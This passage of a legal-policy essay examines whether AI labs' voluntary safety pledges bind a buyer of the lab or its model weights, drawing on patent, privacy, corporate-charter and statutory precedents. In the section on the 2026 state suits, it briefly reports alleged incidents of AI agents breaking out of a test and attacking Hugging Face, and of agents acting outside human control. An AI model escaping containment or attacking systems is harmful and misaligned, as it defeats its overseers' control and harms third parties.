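The FTC's chair, Deborah Majoras, dissented. Later owners of the patents had sent the IEEE their own licensing letters, which left out the $1,000 offer, and the IEEE had published them without objection. Many manufacturers had used the technology without taking a licence, probably because the paperwork would have cost more than the fee. That makes it harder to argue that they relied on the offer.

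No court ruled on the FTC's theory, and the facts were unusually favourable to the agency. The promise named an exact price, the buyer knew about it, and the industry could no longer switch. The National Research Council thought it unclear whether a buyer without notice would have to honour such terms.

More often, buyers have renewed the promise themselves. In 2011 Nortel, a bankrupt Canadian telecoms company, proposed to sell about 4,000 patents free and clear. The IEEE and several companies objected, and the winning group, which included Apple and Microsoft, agreed to keep Nortel's licensing commitments. Google did the same when it bought Motorola Mobility. The US Department of Justice examined both deals, so the buyers had reason to reassure it. But in the bankruptcy of Proxim, a wireless company, the judge approved a patent sale over the FTC's objection, because no sale was possible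 unless the buyers did not have to worry about Proxim's past conduct.

### Clauses written for the next owner

After the N-Data case, some leading standards bodies changed their rules to cover later owners. The usual method is a cascading obligation, which works like a flow-down clause in a licence. Each seller must bind its buyer to the promise, and the buyer must do the same when it sells. The rules vary in strength:

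- The IEEE requires an owner to notify and bind its buyer, who must then notify and bind the next one.
- Three international bodies, the ITU, ISO and IEC, share a policy. In the version that the National Research Council examined, a seller had to obtain the buyer's agreement only for patents it had specifically identified to them. For other patents, reasonable efforts were enough.
- ETSI's clause, added in March 2013, treats FRAND commitments as "encumbrances that bind all successors-in-interest". Sellers must also write the promise into the sale contract, but ETSI intends it to bind the buyer even if they don't.

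ETSI conceded in the same clause that courts in some countries might not accept this interpretation. If they don't, one seller who carelessly fails to bind the buyer can leave later owners free of the promise. A manufacturer may then struggle to find out who was at fault, and a seller who no longer owns the patent may be unable to grant a licence.

A government collecting safety pledges could easily copy ETSI's wording, which would go further than anything in the joint pledges of 2023, 2024 or 2026. But ETSI's promise comes with stronger incentives. A patent owner that makes it can collect royalties from a whole industry, while engineers may design the standard to avoid the invention of an owner that refuses. A lab that declines to sign a voluntary accord risks little more than goodwill.

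### Ericsson's patents in new hands

Even if a promise passes to the buyer, the parties may disagree about what it now requires. In January 2013 Ericsson agreed to transfer 2,185 patents and applications to Unwired Planet, a licensing company, and to receive a share of the royalties. Ericsson said openly that the patents would earn higher, though still fair, royalties outside its own very large portfolio. Unwired Planet later sued Samsung for infringement, and Samsung replied that the sale broke European competition law because it had not fully transferred Ericsson's commitment to license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

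Mr Justice Birss rejected this defence without a trial, but the English Court of Appeal revived part of it in *Samsung Electronics Co Ltd v Telefonaktiebolaget L M Ericsson* (2016). Unwired Planet had given ETSI its own FRAND undertaking, and Lord Justice Kitchin agreed with Birss that anyone could hold the company to it.

The promise not to discriminate was harder to transfer. Ericsson could not have charged Samsung much more than it charged similar companies. Samsung argued that Unwired Planet should have to respect Ericsson's earlier licences too, since otherwise an owner could escape the promise by moving its patents into a new company. Birss had thought this unworkable. He asked what would happen after several sales, whether a court should look at Ericsson's portfolio on the date of the sale or today, how a buyer would learn what was in it, and what to do about a buyer with patents of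 its own. Kitchin accepted that these questions were serious but thought they might have answers, and he allowed the point to go to trial. Samsung took a licence before the trial, so the court never decided the point.

If B took on Lab A's pledges, similar questions would arise, such as whose computers count towards the fifth promised for safety research. A pledge that names a fixed danger threshold and a particular test would leave less to argue about, as National's $1,000 offer did.

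### Three theories of why the promise binds a buyer

Kesan and Hayes compare a FRAND commitment to a servitude on land. In *Patent Transfer and the Bundle of Sticks*, Michaels (2016) discusses their argument and explains that the commitment concerns the use of the patent, and that buyers arguably have notice because the standards and many of the commitments are public. But American law treats patents as personal property, on which courts rarely allow servitudes, and Lab A's deed faced the same obstacle. The National Research Council wanted FRAND commitments to follow the patent but called it speculative whether judges would accept the comparison with land.

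Someone claiming promissory estoppel normally has to show that they acted on the promise. *A Market Reliance Theory for FRAND Commitments and Other Patent Pledges* (Contreras, 2015) builds on that doctrine but proposes that courts presume reliance. The idea comes from securities law, under which investors who bought shares at a price distorted by a public falsehood may not have to prove that they had read it. Under this theory, anyone in the relevant market who had not knowingly rejected a patent pledge could enforce it, including against later buyers of the patent.

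Michaels relies on the rule that people can't sell what they no longer own. A patent is a right to stop others from using an invention. An owner who licenses it to a phone maker gives up the right to stop that phone maker, so a later buyer of the patent doesn't get that right either. Courts have applied this rule even to a buyer who had no notice of the licence. A judge wrote in 1893 that the buyer must find out about licences "as best he can at his own risk". Michaels thinks a FRAND commitment reduces the owner's rights in a similar way. Manufacturers can use it as a defence if the new owner sues them, but it doesn't necessarily let them sue the new owner.

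Michaels's theory has the firmest basis in existing law but would do the least for Lab A's release pledge. It offers a defence against a lawsuit, and B wouldn't be suing anyone by publishing a dangerous model. The theory would better suit a narrower promise, which some labs already make, not to sue researchers who look in good faith for flaws in their systems. If B bought the model and sued one of those researchers over work covered by the promise, the researcher could argue that Lab A had already given up that claim.

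Market reliance is closer to the complaint people would have about B, but its presumption is harder to justify for AI. A manufacturer that follows a standard has to commit to the patented technology, but a business may choose Lab A's model for its price and ability without looking at the safety framework, and can often switch to another model fairly cheaply. The theory also protects people in the relevant market, but the people most at risk from a biological weapon may never have been Lab A's customers.

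### Data already collected and data still to come

The FTC takes a similar view of personal data. In 2015 its staff told businesses that buying a company does not cancel the promises the company made when it collected its customers' data. A buyer that wants to use that data in a materially different way needs the customers' express consent. It can set new terms for data it collects later if it explains the change and gives customers a choice.

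This position rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. Gateway had promised not to share customers' information, but it rented the information to marketers and then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information collected under the old one. Gateway settled without a ruling on that argument.

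**Toysmart.** The online toy shop Toysmart.com, majority-owned by Disney, told customers that it would never share their information with a third party. When it went out of business in 2000, it offered its customer list for sale. The FTC sued for deception, and in July the two sides agreed that Toysmart could sell the list only together with its website, and only to a company in a related business that agreed to follow its privacy policy. The buyer would need customers' consent to use their old data in new ways.

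Commissioner Orson Swindle dissented because he believed any sale to a third party would break the promise, even if the buyer behaved well. Many state attorneys general also objected. The bankruptcy judge declined to approve the terms before there was a buyer, and early in 2001 a Disney subsidiary paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. No buyer had to follow the FTC's terms, but they were still influential. In 2005 Congress restricted bankruptcy sales of personal data that conflict with the seller's privacy policy, and such a sale now usually requires a report from an independent privacy ombudsman.

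Facebook announced in February 2014 that it would buy WhatsApp, a messaging service that had promised not to use people's data for advertising. That April, Jessica Rich, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, warned both companies in a letter that WhatsApp's promises would still apply after the purchase. Breaking them, she wrote, could violate Section 5 of the FTC Act and an existing FTC order against Facebook. The companies would need users' consent before materially changing how they used data they already held.

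In August 2016 WhatsApp announced that it would share users' phone numbers and other account information with Facebook. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of Facebook using the data for advertising. Privacy groups complained to the FTC that this was not the consent Rich had described, but the agency brought no public case over the change. In 2017 the European Commission fined Facebook €110 million, but the fine was for giving misleading information about matching users' accounts during the merger review and did not enforce WhatsApp's promises to its users.

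The genetic-testing company **23andMe** filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, when it held data on about 15 million people. Under its privacy policy, customers' data might be sold in a bankruptcy, but the policy would continue to apply to that data. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson wrote to the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies that any buyer should expressly agree to follow the policy. More than two dozen states sued to stop the company from selling the data without customers' consent.

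TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, won the bidding at $305 million. It agreed to keep the privacy policies, let customers delete their data and leave research projects at any time, and set up a privacy advisory board. If it later sold the genetic data, the next buyer would have to be American and accept the same policies. The judge approved the sale in June 2025 over the remaining objections of California and a few other states.

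Several things helped make 23andMe's result the strongest of the three: the seller's policy already covered a sale, a court had to approve the deal, regulators intervened before it closed, and the buyer already knew the business. WhatsApp's users had only a warning letter, and the FTC did not publicly act on it when the policy changed. Like 23andMe, Lab A could state in its framework that the commitments will apply to its models after any sale. This alone would not bind B, but it would give regulators and a bankruptcy judge something definite to ask B to accept.

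The FTC's distinction between old and new data is less encouraging for safety pledges. Customers can't take back information that a company has already used, so there is good reason to preserve the terms on which they gave it. The nearest equivalent to that old data is a model that people adopted while Lab A's pledge was in force. B's next model is more like data it has not yet collected, and B could probably set new terms for it by announcing them clearly. Most of what matters in a frontier framework concerns the next model. Individuals also can't opt out of the effects of a dangerous model, whereas 23andMe customers could ask the company to delete their data, as about 1.9 million had done by June 2025.

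### When a buyer's silence could be deceptive

The FTC considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The agency doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that a particular customer relied on the claim. Deception law is therefore more promising than promissory estoppel for enforcing pledges that few customers have read.

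A law-firm post, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023), argues that the FTC can enforce that year's White House commitments on this basis. The FTC has brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy programmes and advertising codes. It judges a statement by the overall impression it makes, so cautious drafting doesn't always protect a company. The post concedes that words such as "prioritizing" give companies some discretion, but it considers a promise of internal and external testing definite enough to enforce. It also notes that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so courts have tested the approach less often than the number of cases suggests.

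The post does not discuss buyers. Suppose Lab A promised outside testing before each release, then sold its weights, name and customer contracts to a buyer, B. Whether B deceives anyone by skipping the tests depends largely on what it tells customers.

If B leaves the promise on Lab A's website and releases a model without testing it, B has probably made a misleading statement of its own, so the regulator doesn't need to show that B inherited Lab A's promise. If B quietly deletes the promise but keeps selling under Lab A's name, the claim is harder to make but still plausible. Customers may reasonably believe that a product with the same name still goes through the same tests, and B has not corrected them.

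B is safest if it announces before the next release that it has dropped the promise. Customers then know the truth and B has said nothing false, so the FTC would have to argue that the change was unfair. That requires a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh. In the N-Data case, manufacturers could not easily avoid the new royalties because they had already built Ethernet into their products. A customer who reads B's announcement can often go elsewhere, but the hospital that has put two years of work into Lab A's model has a better argument that it can't avoid the injury, at least until it has had a fair chance to move.

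People who aren't B's customers can't avoid harm from a dangerous model by switching suppliers. But an argument based on that harm would be about the danger of the release, and would apply equally to a lab that had never made a pledge.

### The 2026 suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the suits were coordinated, with the same counsel and long identical passages. Much of their content concerns harm to children and vulnerable users of ChatGPT. The states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

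The Arkansas complaint relies partly on the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Stan (2026) reports in *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* that the state wants $10,000 for each violation, another $10,000 for each violation that hurt an older or disabled person, and money returned to users. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act, so a state suit may be the more serious threat. Arkansas also wants the court to stop OpenAI from testing its most advanced models until outside monitors confirm that its safeguards work. If a judge agreed, something close to a voluntary testing pledge would become a court order, which a buyer of the business might also have to obey.

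Florida sued in June. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports that Texas has sued too. California's suit, filed in November, focuses more closely on frontier safety. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face. It alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but failed to follow its own internal policies. A claim like this could be adapted to a lab that breaks its published framework.

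OpenAI said in a statement carried by Fortune that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and that its review of misaligned models had found nothing close to the July incident. The states' claims remain allegations. Even if they all succeeded, they would not settle what a buyer owes, because they concern what OpenAI itself said and did. A state suing B would have to show that B repeated Lab A's claims, benefited from customers' mistaken belief in them, or did something unlawful regardless of any promise. California has included a claim of the last kind. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state calls OpenAI a public nuisance, a claim that concerns the danger itself.

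### Who would bring the case

Consumer protection law helps only if someone enforces it. The FTC's decision against N-Data passed by one vote, and the agency took no action over WhatsApp's new policy two years after warning against such a change. State enforcement depends less on any one agency, because fifty attorneys general can each decide to sue. But they are elected or appointed officials with other priorities, and harm to children is easier to explain to a jury than a missing evaluation of a model that has not yet hurt anyone.

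Private organisations may sometimes be able to act instead. In November 2026 four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks an injunction and cites the year's incidents of AI agents acting outside human control. A private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time or other resources to counter the practice, unless it did so just to prepare a lawsuit.

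T might qualify if it had paid its own engineers to test a model that B released without the promised checks. It would still have to show that B's conduct was unlawful, unfair or deceptive. If T claimed that B had misled people, it would probably also need evidence that somebody relied on what B said. A customer's contract or purchasing file might provide this by listing Lab A's outside testing among the reasons for choosing its model. A hospital or government department that cares about the testing could record this when it buys, and ask Lab A to promise in the contract that any new owner will continue the tests.

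## Writing the commitment into the company: charters, trusts and investor agreements

Lab A could also write its pledges into its charter, the founding document that sets out a company's purpose, its powers and the rights of its shareholders. Anyone who then invested would be buying into a company whose rules already included those pledges.

A charter applies to whatever the company trains next, unlike a covenant on one model's weights. It is also harder to change than a safety framework, because Delaware law requires both the board and the shareholders to approve an amendment. The charter stays in force if B buys all of Lab A's shares or C invests, and nobody has to prove that either agreed to it.

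Asset sales are the main gap in a charter's protection. When a lab sells its model weights, its charter doesn't bind the buyer, so the charter protects the weights only if it also controls the lab's decision to sell them.

### What an investor is taken to know

A company files its charter with the state, and anyone can order a copy. Courts treat the charter as a contract between the company and its shareholders, and people who buy shares accept its terms even if they haven't read them.

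Shareholder agreements are private, so C might negotiate a veto over Lab A's research budget without the next investor or T, the charity that wants to enforce the pledges, hearing of it. Since 2024 Delaware law has expressly allowed a company to promise a shareholder that it won't take certain actions without that shareholder's consent. Large investors are the obvious users of this rule, but T could also buy a single share and sign an agreement with Lab A that requires T's consent before the lab weakens the release pledge or sells the weights.

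The rules on notice are stricter for limits on who may own the shares. Suppose Lab A's shareholders agree that nobody may sell to a buyer who hasn't signed the pledges. Under section 202 of Delaware's corporate statute, this restriction binds a later buyer who didn't know about it only if the share certificate displays it conspicuously or, for shares without paper certificates, the company's notice to the holder includes it. Section 8-204 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have adopted with small variations, has a similar rule for restrictions that the company itself imposes. Inquiry notice isn't enough under either section, so without the required display or notice, a buyer who had reason to ask but didn't would take the shares free of the restriction.

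Section 202 also exempts shares already issued from a new restriction unless their holders agreed to it or voted for it. Lab A would therefore do best to adopt a restriction before it raises money. Such restrictions are rarely practical once shares trade on a stock exchange.

Most charters describe a company's purpose broadly, but Lab A could write the release pledge into its charter as a limit on the company's powers. Under Section 124 of the Delaware statute, any shareholder can ask a court to stop an act that exceeds those powers, and the state's attorney general can ask the court to stop unauthorised business. T would again need only one share. Nobody seems to have tried this with an AI pledge. It would also be inflexible, because correcting an outdated danger threshold would take a shareholder vote. Lab A could instead keep the technical details in its framework and have the charter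 require an outside body's consent to weaken them.

### Benefit corporations

A benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh. In Delaware, which introduced the form in 2013, directors balance that purpose against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. The law therefore protects directors who delay a profitable release on safety grounds, but it usually also protects those who go ahead.

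Members of the public can't sue to enforce this balance. Shareholders can, but only if they hold at least 2% of the shares between them. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, puts Anthropic's value at $965 billion, so 2% would cost more than $19 billion, but if Anthropic went public, a charity could meet the test with $2 million of shares.

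It would still have trouble winning. The Delaware Court of Chancery first ruled on the duties of a benefit corporation's directors on 29 July 2026, in a case about MPower Financing, a lender to international students. According to the law firm Reed Smith, MPower was short of cash in early 2025, and an independent board committee negotiated funding from two existing investors. Their stake would rise from about 25% to nearly 85% once their debt converted into shares. Other shareholders sued, partly over whether the committee had properly looked for a better offer.

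When directors of an ordinary Delaware company sell control of it, they must seek the best value reasonably available for shareholders, a duty known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that directors of a benefit corporation must balance all three sets of interests even when selling control. Lab A's board could therefore accept a lower bid from a buyer that promised to keep the pledges.

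However, the court dismissed the claims under a statutory safe harbour, which protects informed directors with no personal stake unless nobody of sound judgement would approve their decision. A board that accepted the highest bid and dropped the pledges could probably rely on the same protection. The court suggested that it might examine such sales more closely in future but didn't settle how.

Benefit corporation status is also fairly easy to remove. Delaware used to require two-thirds of the shares to approve the change, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough unless the charter sets a higher figure. A merger into an ordinary company needs no special vote either. B could buy Lab A, merge it into a subsidiary with a standard charter and end the public purpose on the day the deal closes.

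Elon Musk's **xAI** dropped its benefit corporation status without any change of owner. Musk had incorporated the company with that status in Nevada in 2023. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required it to have an outsider assess its public impact every year and to publish a report. State records show that xAI gave up the status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. SpaceX bought the company nearly two years later. The change was on the public record from the start, but a year afterwards Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen to be benefit corporations.

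### Special shares and Anthropic's trust

A company can give an outsider more power by issuing a special class of shares, sometimes just one share, with the right to choose directors or veto a sale. Delaware law gives the holders of such a class a separate vote on any charter amendment that would harm their rights.

A merger can get around that vote. In 1989 a Delaware court held that preferred shareholders had no separate vote on a merger that would eliminate their shares, because the charter required their vote only for certain changes to their rights and did not mention mergers. In *Avatex* (1998), the state's supreme court let preferred shareholders vote because their charter covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". If Lab A issued a special share to T, whether T's veto survived a takeover could depend on whether the charter included those words.

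Anthropic, itself a benefit corporation, has a more elaborate arrangement. In 2023 it set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries. According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees have no financial stake in the company, and the trust holds Class T shares, which have almost no economic value but carry a right to elect directors that was designed to grow in stages. The trust can now elect a majority of Anthropic's seven directors. In January 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a new trustee, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court.

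The trust chooses directors but doesn't run the company. If Anthropic released a model in breach of its own safety framework, the trustees could replace directors over time, but their power to elect directors wouldn't let them stop the release. When Anthropic announced the trust, it said the trustees would receive notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. That could warn them of a sale, but notice alone wouldn't let them block it. Anthropic also said that the company itself and groups of long-standing shareholders with large enough holdings could enforce the trust agreement, but it gave the public no such right.

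Anthropic's shareholders can change the company's trust without the trustees' consent if a large enough majority agrees. Longterm Wiki reports that, before November 2025, one way to do this required 75% of the voting power, excluding Class T shares and non-voting preferred stock. The other depended on majorities of the founders' and preferred shares. Anthropic said in 2023 that the required majorities would rise as the trust gained power.

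There is a reasonable case for letting shareholders vote to remove the trust. Nobody elects the trustees, they could make serious mistakes, and many investors would hesitate to fund a company whose board was permanently controlled by people they couldn't remove. But shareholders may lose money when the company is cautious, and this vote lets them remove the body that is supposed to protect that caution.

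Anthropic confidentially filed a draft prospectus for an initial public offering on 1 June 2026, and was reportedly preparing to give its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other founders shares with extra votes. Those votes could help the founders stop outside investors from weakening the trust, and would make a hostile takeover harder. If they also count towards the majority needed to change the trust, the trust's survival will depend more on what the founders want.

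### OpenAI's bargain with two attorneys general

OpenAI started as a charity and later raised money through a for-profit company that the charity controlled. In December 2024 it proposed ending that control and leaving the charity to make grants in areas such as health and education. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could object because they supervise charities. In May 2025 OpenAI told California's attorney general that the charity would keep control (OpenAI, 2025).

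OpenAI completed its recapitalisation, the reorganisation of its ownership, in October 2025. The business became a benefit corporation, in which the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26%. It also received special Class N shares. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists what OpenAI agreed to:

- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
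- On safety and security issues, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. This rule is in the company's charter.
- The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or agree to a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that in investors' contracts usually covers mergers and sales of most of the business.

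Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings (2025) also set conditions for not objecting. Her review focused on keeping the safety mission ahead of investors' financial interests and keeping the non-profit in control.

These terms come closer to Lab A's release pledge than anything in Anthropic's trust, because they give a specific committee the power to stop a model. They also protect the Class N shares against changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", and the court based its decision in *Avatex* on similar wording.

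OpenAI's foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control. The notice period doesn't start until the notice is complete, and the attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense. The memorandum gives the attorney general no express veto. To stop the deal, the state would probably have to argue in court that the foundation's directors were betraying its charitable mission.

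The memorandum also doesn't require a buyer to accept the same terms. The foundation's control lasts only while it holds the Class N shares, and its board can decide to give them up. After that, a buyer of the whole company could vote to remove the safety rule from the charter. The rule would not bind a buyer of the weights alone, even if it stayed in the charter. A non-exclusive licence like Microsoft's might not count as a sale or a change of control. The foundation therefore has its best chance to bind a buyer before it consents to a sale, when it can refuse unless the buyer signs equivalent promises.

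It is doubtful whether the foundation would refuse. *Not For Private Gain's Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring (2025)*, from a campaign that had opposed the original plan, calls the outcome a substantial improvement but notes that the two boards had the same members, with one exception. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Jennings required that, within a year, at least two members of the foundation's board serve only on that board. In the same article, a critic named Weissman called the foundation's control "illusory" because no one had seen the foundation impose its values on the business.

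The campaign also worries about the foundation's financial interests. The foundation will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which may give it a reason to favour speed. Other shareholders can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about nine in ten of the remaining votes would have to be in favour. That required share will fall if new investment dilutes the foundation's stake.

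State officials also have their own aims. The first term in California's memorandum is about keeping OpenAI's headquarters in the state, and the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) mentions this alongside safety. The two parties can end the memorandum only by agreeing in writing, but a future attorney general could agree.

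### Ben & Jerry's

Lab A might instead bind a buyer through the sale contract. Ben & Jerry's, an ice-cream maker known for its political campaigns, tried this when it agreed to a takeover by the consumer-goods group Unilever in 2000. *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022), a court filing by the company's co-founder, includes the merger agreement.

The agreement gave Ben & Jerry's its own board of 11 directors. Unilever's American subsidiary, Conopco, chose one director and appointed the chief executive, who also had a seat. An outside company chose two. The other seven were independent directors who nominated their own successors, and Conopco could remove one only if a majority of the seven asked it to. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and for protecting the brand, and it could block new products, recipe changes and marketing. Conopco kept control of finances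 and operations, including the final say on the annual business plan.

The promises lasted for different lengths of time. Unilever could not make large job cuts for two years or move the business out of Vermont for five. Charitable donations had to continue for at least ten years, and after that for as long as the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's work remained reasonably acceptable to Unilever. The board's powers had no end date. The Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026) quotes a Unilever lawyer as saying of them, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

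The arrangement lasted about two decades without a major public breakdown. Plaintiffs in a later lawsuit against Unilever credit the board with saving a factory in Vermont and resisting cheaper ingredients. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever sold the rights to the brand there without the board's consent, and the independent directors sued in July 2022. The two sides settled that December, but the directors sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking statements about Gaza. They later added a claim about criticism of President Trump. Unilever denied censoring the company.

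Unilever spun off its ice-cream business, Magnum, in December 2025. According to the plaintiffs, Magnum had told investors that Ben & Jerry's governance "will not change as a result of the Demerger". Within days, it adopted new eligibility rules for Ben & Jerry's directors, including a nine-year limit that counted past service. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight directors had gone by late January. The former directors argue that disqualifying them amounted to removing them, which the agreement forbade.

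On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that the dismissed claims mostly concern how the company operates. The judge held that neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on Ben & Jerry's behalf. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over missed payments.

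Castel also made Magnum the main defendant in place of Unilever. The plaintiffs had opposed this because they wanted Unilever to answer for its own conduct. As a result, a second owner now has to defend claims about promises made in 2000. Uncertainty about who could enforce the mission damaged it more than the change of owner did. Ben & Jerry's was a party to the merger agreement, but its board was not. The plaintiffs argued that if the board couldn't sue in the company's name, the parent company would have to sue itself. Castel acknowledged a tension between the board's responsibilities and the limits on its power to sue, but found the board's powers "limited and outlined exhaustively", as quoted in DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026).

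Days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. Cohen said the appointments were improper, while a company spokesperson said they followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch*). The foundation had already warned in July that its operations were at risk without Magnum's money, although Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to funding it (Harvey, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*). Ben & Jerry's former chair, Anuradha Mittal, is suing both companies for defamation. In September Magnum accused her of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" (Claims Journal, 2026, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*).

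Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026) describes corporate lawyers asking whether the structure was ever designed to last. Two decades would be a long time for an AI pledge to last, since that period would span many generations of models. But the structure was most strained when the board took positions its owner strongly opposed, and a safety pledge has to work in that situation.

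If Lab A sold itself to B, T should therefore sign the merger agreement as a party, with its own right to sue over each safety promise. Lawyers can draft such rights, as the Ben & Jerry's agreement shows. It let certain outsiders enforce some of its terms and required their signatures to amend them. Lab A's agreement should also fix the eligibility rules for any independent directors, and T's funding should not depend on B's approval. The computing pledge would still be weak if B had the final say on the budget, as Conopco did.

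### What investors paid for these limits

Investors who paid less because of a safety commitment would get a windfall if they could drop it later, just as the buyer of the garden in Leicester Square would have if he had been freed from the covenant to keep it as a garden.

Unilever (2000) valued its purchase of Ben & Jerry's at $326 million, about 24 times the company's operating income in 1999. That doesn't look like a heavy discount, but nobody knows what Unilever would have paid without the independent board. The plaintiffs say Unilever's lawyers designed the board to make its bid stand out. If so, the board's limits on Unilever were part of what it offered for the company, and removing them would take back part of that offer.

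OpenAI's investors bargained more openly. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, said in 2025 that it could cut its planned investment from as much as $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that it would "maybe be easier" to raise money as a "fully normal company". The restructuring removed the caps on investors' profits, under which any returns above a set level would have gone to the non-profit. The safety committee kept its power to halt a release, which two attorneys general had insisted on. Investors seem to have pushed hardest against the profit caps, the limit that most clearly cost them money.

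Anthropic reached its $965 billion valuation with the trust in place, so the trust has not deterred investors. They may think that a reputation for safety attracts customers and is worth the loss of control. They may also expect the trustees never to choose directors who would hold back a profitable model, or believe that shareholders could get enough votes to change the trust if the trustees did choose such directors. The valuation is consistent with all of these explanations. A lab could run a better test by selling shares under a trust that no shareholder vote could remove and seeing whether investors asked for a discount.

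## Duties placed by statute on whoever develops or controls the model

A charter binds the company that adopts it, but not someone who buys only the model's weights. Legislators can close that gap by putting duties directly on each new holder. Hygiene rules work this way. Someone who buys a restaurant has to follow them whether or not the seller mentioned them, even if a bankruptcy judge sold the restaurant free of the old owner's debts.

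More broadly, many supporters of AI legislation object to companies writing their own safety rules at all. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for binding government standards. Two months later, three members of Congress published an outline of a federal bill, the SAFE AI Act. One of them, Sara Jacobs, said it would ensure that "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise", according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

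This argument applies better to Lab A's release pledge than to its computing pledge. No American legislature has required a lab to spend a fifth of its computing power on safety research, and none seems likely to. A weak statute could even end a stronger promise. The 2023 White House commitments, for example, were to last only until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

### What California and New York require

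American states have so far mostly required developers to keep their own safety promises, rather than meet standards written into law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires a "large frontier developer" to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessments and the security of unreleased weights, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called this a "very light-touch approach" and said it was much narrower than a 2024 bill that the governor had vetoed.

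New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has nearly the same requirements as California's law. If a large developer breaks its own framework, California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If Lab A sold a model for $1 billion, a $1 million penalty would be 0.1 per cent of the price. Neither statute expressly lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a release.

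T, the charity in Lab A's deed, can't sue under the RAISE Act, which creates no private right of action. In California, it could try suing under the Unfair Competition Law, but a court might decide that the legislature meant only the attorney general to enforce SB 53.

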